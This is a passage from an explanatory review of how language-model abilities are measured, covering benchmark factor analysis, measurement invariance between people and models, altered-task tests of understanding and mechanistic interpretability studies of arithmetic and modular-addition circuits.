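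The factor could be a real ability even if it were closely related to model size. Hours of practice predict how well people play the piano, but playing well is still a skill. Hardy and colleagues analysed six benchmarks from the same leaderboard, including BIG-Bench Hard. After adjusting for differences in training and in who had submitted the model, they found that their general factor rose reliably with size. Most of the factors for individual benchmarks did not, although the one for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU, rose to some extent. They conclude that the general factor reflects a general capability and that larger models have more of it.

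Kearns's statistical evidence for adding size is mixed. With transformed scores, the size term improved the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). But chi-squared, the ordinary measure of misfit, rose from 1,547 to 2,127. The lower Akaike value suggests that knowing a model's size helps account for its scores, which is compatible with larger models having more of a general ability.

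Kearns also tested whether the proposed method makes better predictions. He left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to work out how those scores depended on the abilities, and predicted the top 20%. He mainly compared the proposed method with observational scaling laws, which use principal components instead of factors. Principal components summarise all the variation in the scores, including errors peculiar to a single task.

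The proposed method had a lower average squared error (1.156 compared with 1.473) and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. Predictions from size alone had an average error of 3.561. But the difference between the two main methods was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). A more sensitive test, which compares their errors task by task, also finds no significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.18). One task, Temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of the difference between the averages. Without it, the averages would be 0.89 and 0.99.

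The two methods also differ in ways other than how they treat size, so even if one had clearly outperformed the other, that would not have shown that the size term was responsible. Kearns acknowledges that the study is observational and can't establish what causes the scores. Its firmest result is that a claim such as "one factor explains 72% of the common variance" can depend on whether the researcher transformed the scores, even when the models and tasks are the same.

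### Measurement invariance

The evidence so far concerns tests taken by language models. A comparison between models and people also requires measurement invariance, which means that a test works in the same way for both groups. If a person and a model have the same level of an ability, they should have the same chance of getting any particular score. Sühr and colleagues give the formal condition:

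F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

*X* is the score, *F* is the distribution of scores, *ξ* is the ability, *y* is a particular level of that ability, and *g* is the group, either people or models. The equation means that once we know a test taker's ability, also knowing whether it is a person or a model doesn't help us predict the score.

A simple way to check is to compare the relation between score and ability in the two groups:

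X = α + λξ + ε

where *α* is the expected score at an ability of zero, *λ* is the loading and *ε* is random error. Suppose *α* is 50 for people and 60 for models, perhaps because models have seen some of the questions, while *λ* is 10 for both. Ignoring error, a score of 80 then means an ability of 3 in a person but only 2 in a model. Scores can still be used to compare models with one another, because a difference of 10 points means one unit of ability in either group. Psychologists call this weaker condition, in which only the loadings have to match, metric invariance. If the loadings differed as well, even the gaps between scores would mean different things.

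The clearest failures come from personality questionnaires. These often include reverse-keyed items, so that someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I tend to be quiet". *GYROval* (2026) cites results in which answers to the two kinds of item correlated negatively in people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively in language models (+0.61 to +0.81), which tended to agree or disagree with both. This kind of bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variance in people's answers and 81% to 90% in the models'.

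Average scores can hide the problem. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to every item, its answers to reversed items are scored as 2, so its average is 3 when there are equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items. Sühr and colleagues report average human scores of 2.89 to 3.66 on one such questionnaire, so the model would look typically human even though its answers didn't depend on the content of any item.

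Agreement among the items isn't enough either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which three models took a standard personality test. Answers to items on the same scale sometimes agreed (high internal consistency), but the five factors found in people were missing. Sühr and colleagues cite *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which found that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not transfer to models' behaviour on related tasks.

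These examples concern personality and attitudes, so they don't show that mathematics tests fail in the same way. Whether a sum is correct doesn't depend on whether a person or a model gives it. The problem arises when someone uses the score to infer a broader human ability, because the questions that best indicate general ability in people may indicate it poorly in models.

Invariance can fail between models too. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If these questions all count equally, a 10-point improvement in law raises their average by about 8.5 points, and the same improvement in chemistry raises it by about 1.5. A developer could therefore raise a model's score considerably by training it on law. Sühr and colleagues argue that it would be absurd to say this had increased the model's general intelligence. The higher score would still be evidence about the model's knowledge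 of law.

They would stop using human tests to measure human-like traits in AI and instead develop tests for the ways models actually differ. Freiesleben prefers to start with human theories, because people will interpret a word like "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend. These positions are compatible if researchers use a human theory to define reasoning, then write new tests and validate them on models. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly recommend borrowing psychologists' validation methods without simply giving psychologists' tests to language models.

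*GYROval* notes that some researchers consider strict invariance excessively restrictive, and that a widely used index of human values fails to meet it across countries. How much a failure matters depends on its type and on the comparison being made. A bias that shifts every model's score by the same 10 points invalidates a comparison between people and models but not a ranking of the models. When models agree with both a statement and its opposite, even ranking them on the trait those statements are meant to measure has little meaning.

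## Using changed tasks to tell mechanisms apart

A test may work the same way for every system and still not show how any of them produces its answers. Researchers can learn something about this without looking inside a model by changing the task so that different mechanisms would give different answers, then seeing which answers the model gives.

### Choosing the items

The procedure has four steps:

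1. List the mechanisms that could have produced the model's scores so far.
2. Work out what each would answer on new items, and keep the items on which they disagree.
3. Give the model those items and compare its answers, including its mistakes, with the predictions.
4. Rule out other reasons for failure, such as an unfamiliar format or a longer answer.

Suppose a model gets all 10,000 two-digit sums right, and an evaluator wants to know whether it is a column adder or an estimator. A column adder whose rule repeats also gets every three-digit sum right. On three-digit sums, the estimator's ruler reading can be off by up to 40 in either direction, and it has to be within about 4 of the true sum for the answer to be right. If every whole-number error up to 40 is equally likely, the estimator gets about one sum in nine right. On a test of 18 three-digit sums, it would get about 2 right, compared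 with all 18 for the column adder.

If the model gets 2 right, it may be an estimator, or it may have trouble with how its software splits longer numbers into tokens. Its mistakes can help distinguish these explanations. The estimator always gets the last digit right and misses by 10, 20, 30 or 40. A model that misread the numbers would be unlikely to make only such mistakes.

The evaluator can also include control items, which look like the test items but don't depend on the step she suspects is faulty. Suppose she suspects that a model adds column by column but drops the carries when the numbers have more than two digits. Such a model would return 731 instead of 841 for 472 + 369, but would correctly return 777 for 412 + 365, which needs no carrying. If the model gets sums like the first wrong and sums like the second right, the length of the numbers can't be the reason.

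Linguists and psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability or knowledge. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) proposes connecting the two by dividing the properties of a task into those that determine the right answer and those that merely accompany it. In "orangutans are primates", the verb is "are" because the subject is plural, and adding "a genus of apes" after "orangutans" doesn't change that. A competent system's answers should therefore depend only on the first kind of property. Davies and colleagues alter these properties inside the model, but an evaluator can use the same division to choose which parts of a question to change.

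### Word overlap and reworded arithmetic

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) is a well-known early example. It concerns a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. A model can often succeed by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This rule is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on a benchmark's items but not on the wider task. McCoy and colleagues built items on which it fails. For instance, "The judge thanked the actor" does not imply "The actor thanked the judge", although both sentences contain the same words.

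In 2020 McCoy and colleagues reported that models with nearly equal scores on a standard benchmark differed widely on items of this kind. If the shortcut fails on only 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, a model that relies on it loses at most one percentage point, but it would get nothing right on a test made up entirely of such items.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applied a similar idea to mathematical problems, using templates to generate variants. From a template such as "N buys x boxes of y pencils", a researcher can make thousands of problems that all have the answer x × y. A model that multiplies should do equally well on all of them, while one that remembers the original answer should fail when the numbers change. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, cite the work as showing that models could be brittle when small details of a problem changed. A lower score on the variants counts against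 a general method only if they are as easy as the originals, because a model that can work out 4 × 6 may get 47 × 68 wrong. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, so the result is not evidence that current models have the same weakness.

### Defining a concept and using it

Exams for people also rely on assumptions about how people go wrong. Examiners can't ask about every case, so they write questions that expose the usual misunderstandings. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that the same questions are valid tests for language models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways that people do.

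They call any way of sorting possible examples into valid and invalid an interpretation of a concept. Let *f\** be the correct interpretation and *F* the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* for which the following is true:

if *f* is in *F*, and *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f\**

Anyone who answers all the keystone questions correctly has understood the concept. Suppose some people correctly think the lines of a haiku have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and everyone else thinks they have 5, 8 and 5. A single poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables is then a keystone, because only people with the correct interpretation will accept it as a haiku. But a model that accepts every three-line poem whose first line has five syllables would pass this keystone and be wrong about many other poems. The examiner had no reason to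 write a question that exposes the model's interpretation, because no person holds it. Mancoridis and colleagues call passing the keystones without understanding the concept "potemkin understanding", after the fake Potemkin villages.

To find out how common it is, they tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used definitions as keystones, on the grounds that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood what a haiku is. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how the models used the concepts they had defined correctly:

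- In classification, a model had to decide whether an example was an instance of the concept. The failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, so about 27.5% of the answers were wrong.
- In generation, it had to produce an example that met extra conditions. It failed 40% of the time.
- In editing, it had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept. It again failed 40% of the time.

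In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe such combinations of answers as ones no human would give, but they didn't test people on the tasks. Their examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make are persuasive, though they chose them for that purpose. But many people can define iambic pentameter and still write a bad line of it. Some answer keys also depended on judgement. The researchers used the majority vote of three psychologists to decide whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias, so a person who knew the definition might also disagree with the key. Without a human score, the failure rates show that being able to define a concept doesn't guarantee being able to use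 it, but they don't show that models are worse than people in this respect.

Giving a correct definition may be too weak a test of whether a model understands a concept. In a further analysis, Mancoridis and colleagues also required a number of correct classifications to pass. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on other questions.

The extra conditions may also have caused some failures. In game theory, a model might have to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, which are those where no player can do better without another doing worse, and sometimes every number in the table had to be different. Across the seven models, the average failure rate for generation was about 71% in game theory and 16% for psychological biases, where the model had to write an example that showed two biases and avoided a third. These averages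 come from only about ten answers per model in each area, but the gap suggests that much of the difficulty in game theory came from meeting exact numerical conditions. A good control would be to ask for tables that meet similar conditions but don't involve the concept.

A second experiment is less open to this objection. Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write valid and invalid examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether its own examples were valid. On a scale where 0 is complete agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, but o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. GPT-4o's judgments therefore often conflicted with its own examples, while DeepSeek-R1's almost always agreed with them. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent and still use a concept incorrectly.

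### The same test on newer models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Beger and colleagues adapted its method for five more recent models, all older than GPT-6 Astra: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. Beger and colleagues tested them on 400 public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the game-based ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

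For every puzzle, PotARCin adds five tests of the same rule. The model must write a program that applies the rule, tell correct pairs of grids from incorrect ones, make a new correct pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid. PotARCin checks the answers with separate programs that implement the rule.

On the ordinary puzzles, the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 84% and 89%, MiniMax scored 72.9% and Kimi scored 63.4%. The models passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. The model that scored lowest on the ordinary puzzles did not score lowest on the five tests, so the ranking changed too.

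These figures exaggerate the gap in understanding, because requiring five successes lowers the score even if a model knows the rule. A model that passes each test 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time if its failures were unrelated. Beger and colleagues report this kind of baseline alongside their results. Chance also affects which puzzles a model passes in each run. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 of them in both. So its failures on at least 39 puzzles in the second run can't have been due to a lasting inability. Most models also ran with little reasoning effort, to save money.

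The more telling result is that models often contradicted their own rule even after writing a correct program for it. In these cases, the model had found the rule, so it must have failed for another reason. It may have had trouble with another part of the task, such as drawing a grid accurately.

Beger and colleagues also made 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen. On these, the models passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time. Two or three colleagues tried each puzzle and at least one solved it, but they tried only the ordinary version. The objection to the earlier study therefore applies here too, because nobody knows how often people who solve one of these puzzles would also pass the five tests.

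### Comparing answers with stated rules

A model can also solve an ordinary puzzle using a rule that the puzzle's designers didn't intend. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked models to state the rule as well as draw the answer grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles designed to be easy for people and based on 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) had reported that GPT-4 solved only 25% of them.

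Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received the grids either as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, or as images. The researchers read the rules and sorted them into three groups: rules that captured the intended idea, rules that fitted the examples in some other way, and rules that didn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude proposed finding the values that occurred least often and taking the second smallest, which gave the right grid.

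These are the results when the models had a medium budget for reasoning and could run code:

| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: correct grids | 75.6% | 55.0% | 60.4% |
| Text: correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | About 27% | About 19% | About 27% |
| Images: correct grids | 29.2% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| Images: intended rules | 40.0% | 14.4% | 23.5% |

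The second row gives shares of the correct grids, and the other rows give shares of all the puzzles. Accuracy overstates how often the models found the intended idea when the puzzles were text, and understates it when they were images. With images, the models often stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid, frequently because they misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object. An evaluator who saw only the image score might conclude that o3 can't form the relevant concepts, when part of its problem was seeing and drawing.

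People had solved 73% of the puzzles at the first attempt, and only about 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The comparison is not quite fair, because people saw images rather than numbers, and someone given a table of digits might also notice patterns among the digits. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. Others have taken high scores on the text version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and Beger and colleagues argue that these results count against that inference however people would perform on that version. The human data are also incomplete, since about 19% of the rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify, and the earlier study had collected no rules for incorrect grids.

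A model's stated rule also may not be how it found its answer. The models' rules matched their grids in more than 90% of cases, which makes it less likely that the rules were irrelevant to the answers, but a model could find an answer one way and then write a different rule that fits it. The rules also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, they put a model's three rules in the same group in only about 55% of cases. The results are better evidence about how often models use such rules than about how a model solves any particular puzzle.

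Format also mattered, because the standard scoring rejects grids with extra brackets or commas. When the researchers accepted these grids, Claude's score on the text version without code rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, while most other scores hardly changed. Anyone who compared Claude's original score with o3's 77.1% would have mistaken a difference in following instructions for a difference in reasoning.

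### Testing a predictor of orbits for Newton's laws

Another way to investigate a mechanism is to teach the model a new task and see how it generalises. Many rules fit a small set of examples, and the kind a learner tends to adopt is called its inductive bias. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses inductive bias to test whether a model that predicts the movement of planets has learned the physics behind it.

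Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the geometry of their orbits, but he couldn't explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton's laws gave the same orbits and also described the forces that produced them. Both methods predict positions well, so accurate positions alone can't show which one a system uses. Asking the system for the forces can, because Kepler's geometry doesn't include them.

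Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems extremely well. Its average squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stayed where it was.

They then made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. The number to predict depended in a simple way on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine motion in Newton's theory. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared its predictions for other orbits with those of an "oracle", a simple program that received the Newtonian quantities directly. If the original model had organised its knowledge around these quantities, its copies should have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. The copies often failed to do this, and they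 often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

The researchers also trained the model to predict gravitational force, which follows the law

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. They used software that searches for a formula to match the model's predictions, and repeated the search for five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not involve distance at all. When they applied the same procedure to the oracle, it recovered Newton's law all five times. This is a useful control, because it shows that neither the data nor the search software was to blame.

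However, the oracle had an easier task because it didn't have to work out the masses from the orbits. The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a model can predict orbits without representing it. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion, but it still didn't recover the law.

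Failing to find Newton's law doesn't show what the model was doing instead. In a second experiment, on the board game Othello, the researchers tested a specific alternative. They trained models on lists of moves, and the models' preferred next move was legal more than 99% of the time. A model that kept track of the board should treat two lists the same way if they lead to the same position, and differently if they don't. But a model that kept track only of which moves were legal would tend to confuse different positions that allow the same next moves.

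The results favoured the second description. On a scale where 1 means that a model always separates different positions, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.63 for positions with different legal moves and 0.46 for positions with the same legal moves. Four other kinds of network showed the same pattern.

The models had still learned a good deal about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer further to predict which player had more pieces, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network of the same design without the original training. The probe measures what a model tends to rely on when it learns from a few examples, so a low score doesn't mean that the model lacks the relevant information.

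A smaller experiment with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is much weaker evidence. Each model received a list of a planet's positions, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt didn't identify the values as forces, so the models had to guess what they were before applying any physics. Their failure doesn't show whether they could use Newton's law if told it was relevant.

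### What a finite set of items can exclude

Testing each puzzle's rule on more grids makes it harder for a wrong rule to pass by luck. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles about the 16 ConceptARC concepts, each with ten test grids. Among the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B had the highest average accuracy, at 63.5%. But the best model got all ten grids right on just under 24% of the puzzles.

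If a model had a 63.5% chance of success on every grid, regardless of the puzzle, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles. Successes must therefore cluster in certain puzzles, as they would if the model had found a good rule for some and not for others. Even a model that always knew the rule would get all ten right on only 60% of puzzles if it slipped on 5% of grids. A failure on one grid in ten therefore looks more like a slip than a wrong rule, and the evaluator should examine the mistake before deciding.

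By the same arithmetic, a shortcut that gives the right answer on half of all possible grids has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten random ones. If it works on 90% of grids, its chance is 35%, and if it works on 99%, its chance is 90%. An evaluator would need about 300 random grids to reduce that last figure to 5%, but she would need only one grid if she had thought of the shortcut in advance and chosen a grid on which it fails.

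Some shortcuts are hard to think of. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to identify the shape at the bottom of a pile. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. Beger and colleagues note that this rule would also have worked on the other test grids for the same puzzle, so a perfect score on them would not have revealed it. Davies and colleagues point out more generally that a finite set of items can't cover every limitation that might matter.

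A model's answers can therefore support one mechanism over the others on the evaluator's list, but they can't rule out mechanisms she hasn't thought of.

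## Looking inside the model for the mechanism

Looking inside a model, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability, can reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought of. Anyone with a model's weights can record every step of its calculation, but the record consists of billions of unlabelled numbers, and it is hard to find out which ones matter and what they represent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that what models can do has grown faster than researchers' ability to explain how they do it.

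### Probes, patching and ablation

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and then a block of neurons, each producing a single number, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely answer.

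A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one piece of information from a layer's activations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used probes on Meta's Llama3-8B as it completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They trained a separate probe for each layer and each position in the prompt, and each probe had to pick the right answer from 1,000 options. Only probes at the last position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards, could do this accurately. The answer is therefore present in those activations, but the probes can't show that the model uses it, because activations can carry information that doesn't affect the output.

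Activation patching tests whether the information has an effect. Researchers run the model on two prompts, record an activation from the second run, and copy it into the first. Nikankin and colleagues paired "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, with prompts such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They measured the effect of each patch as

E = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

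where *P* is the probability of an answer before the patch and *P\** is its probability afterwards. Suppose a patch cuts the probability of 158 from 80% to 40% and raises that of 38 from 1% to 2%. Both fractions equal 1, so *E* is 1. A patch that changes nothing scores 0.

Ablation is a cruder method, in which researchers disable a component by setting its activation to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and see what the model can no longer do. The average is usually safer, because the rest of the model may never receive a zero from that component in normal use.

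In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) combined probes with ablation. They gave models small tree diagrams with randomly labelled points and asked for the shortest path from one point to another. Their probes could read from the activations how far apart two points were in the tree and how deep each point was. The researchers then took one layer of a reasoning model with 14 billion weights and removed the six directions the probes had found. Accuracy fell about as far as when they removed the six directions along which the activations varied most. This is good evidence that the model was using the information, at least on small trees.

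The results on GSM8K's word problems were less clear. Among problems that the reasoning model had previously solved, removing the probes' directions lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for random directions. In a chat model of the same size, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points. Yet the probes recovered the structure of the solutions about equally well in both models, with correlations of 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth in the reasoning model, and 0.26 and 0.52 in the chat model. How well a probe recovers a structure is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on that structure. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that removing these directions may have damaged something else that varies with the tree structure.

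### Testing a proposed circuit

Patching and ablation identify the parts of a model that matter, and a circuit is a claim about how those parts work together. Nikankin and colleagues propose a circuit for arithmetic in which a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position, where neurons in the middle and late layers produce the answer.

A circuit should reproduce the behaviour when researchers ablate everything outside it. Nikankin and colleagues measured this with a quantity called faithfulness:

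F = (N(circuit) − N(nothing)) / (N(model) − N(nothing))

*N* is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any answer. *N*(nothing) is *N* when every component is ablated, and *N*(model) is 1, because Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts that the model got right. If *N* were 0.5 with nothing running and 0.98 with only the circuit running, *F* would be 0.48/0.5 = 0.96, which is the average they found. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 could still get far fewer than 96% of the problems right, because whenever *N* is even slightly below 1, some wrong answer has a higher logit than the right one. An evaluator should also ask for the circuit's accuracy.

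A circuit can reproduce a behaviour without including every part of the model that can produce it. Suppose two separate groups of neurons in a model, A and B, can each add on their own. A researcher who has found only A will see correct sums when she ablates everything else. To find out whether her circuit is complete, she also has to ablate A and leave the rest of the model intact. If the model still adds correctly, the circuit is missing neurons that can also add.

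The whole model would pass both of these tests, so a researcher also has to check a circuit for unnecessary parts. She removes each part in turn and sees whether performance suffers. She also has to remove parts in groups, because if two parts do the same job, removing either one alone would change nothing, and she might wrongly discard both. Nikankin and colleagues trimmed their circuit to 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, about 1.5% of the total, and it still had high faithfulness.

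Researchers have not settled on common standards for these tests. Barez and colleagues propose a single framework for judging claims about mechanisms.

### How a small network does modular addition

One of the most complete accounts of a mechanism explains how a model does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, then worked out from its weights and activations how it added.

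The network places the numbers around a circle, so adding their angles wraps the sum automatically. If the numbers were in order, each step would be 360°/113, or about 3.19°, which would put 55 at 175.2° and 71 at 226.2°. These angles add up to 401.4°, a full turn plus 41.4°, which is the position of 13.

The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it needs a way to get the cosine and sine of the sum. It uses two identities from school trigonometry, where *w* is the angle of one step:

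cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 55 and 71 the calculation is

(−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.750

(0.083)(−0.692) + (−0.997)(−0.722) = 0.662

which are the cosine and sine of 41.4°. The network then scores every possible answer *c* using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

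The score is 1 when *c* is the right answer, and lower for every other number. But 14 is only one step from 13 and would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate the two reliably. The network therefore does the calculation on several circles with different step sizes. In the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the steps were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic one. On the first of these circles a step is 44.6°, so 14 scores only 0.71. On that circle 21 still scores nearly 1, because it is eight steps from 13 and eight steps of 44.6° nearly complete a turn, but it scores much lower on some of the other circles. If all five circles counted equally, 13 would score 5 in total, 21 would score 1.4 and 14 would score −2.0.

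Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. If it is right, the network's output depends on ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only those directions halved the network's loss, which is higher when the network gives the right answers less probability. Removing them raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73). The researchers also replaced each of 433 of the 512 neurons with a formula made of sines and cosines from a single circle, and the accuracy didn't change, which is stronger evidence than most claims about a mechanism have.

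### Progress that the test score missed

The network took thousands of epochs, or passes through the training data, to learn this method. It got every training pair right early on but did badly on unseen pairs until around 10,000 epochs, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five circles the finished network used, they took two measurements on copies saved earlier in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only those circles contribute to the output. It falls as the circles become able to do the task. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those circles are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circles.

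| Epochs | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Low | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Jumps to nearly 100% | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle period, an evaluator who saw only the test score would have reported no progress, even though the network was building the circuit that later solved the task. Nanda and colleagues attribute the jump to weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. Training eventually removes the memorised answers because they need larger weights than the circles do.

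These measurements relied on hindsight, because nobody could have known which circles to track until the network had finished training. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when such a jump will happen. The delay depends on training conditions. There was no gap between seen and unseen pairs when the networks had enough training data, and the networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar penalty.

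*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a move from memorisation to principled understanding. This is reasonable on a model-based account of understanding, since the network has come to represent the circular structure of the problem. But the understanding is narrow, because the network has inputs and outputs for only 113 numbers and so can't add with a modulus of 127.

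### Equal accuracy from different algorithms

A network can learn modular addition perfectly without using the method that Nanda and colleagues found. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small network to add with a modulus of 59. One was an ordinary transformer. The other had fixed attention, which gave every position the same weight whatever the numbers were. Both reached 100% accuracy, but the ordinary transformer added angles, a method the researchers call the Clock, while the other used a method they call the Pizza.

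A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between them. On a 12-hour clock face, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both make 8, and both midpoints lie towards 4. 9 + 11 also makes 8, and its midpoint lies towards 10, on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network finds the answer by finding the line nearest to the midpoint. The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 + 7 makes 8 and 2 + 8 makes 10, but both midpoints are at the exact centre.

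This weakness gave the researchers a way to tell the methods apart. For numbers *a* and *b* and a possible answer *c*, the logits on one circle are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the second formula depends on the distance between the two numbers, so in a Pizza network the right answer's logit should be large when the numbers are close together on the circle and small when they are nearly opposite each other. The network with fixed attention followed this pattern closely. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

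Both networks had perfect scores, but when the researchers kept only the three main circles, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%, while the Clock network still got every sum right. The Pizza network had been using additional circles for the pairs that the main ones handled badly.

The two methods don't cover everything that networks do. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the study, and 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clear circles. The rest used other arrangements, such as lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

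### How language models add

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, and their methods are less tidy. Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in Llama3-8B's arithmetic circuit and found that most followed simple rules. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range.

No such rule can give the answer alone, but several together can. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model is solving 226 − 68. One neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those of answers that end in 8, and a third raises those of answers from 140 to 165. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three rules, so it gets the highest total score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Each rule applies to many problems, so the rules aren't a stored table of answers,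 but they also aren't a sequence of steps like column addition. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

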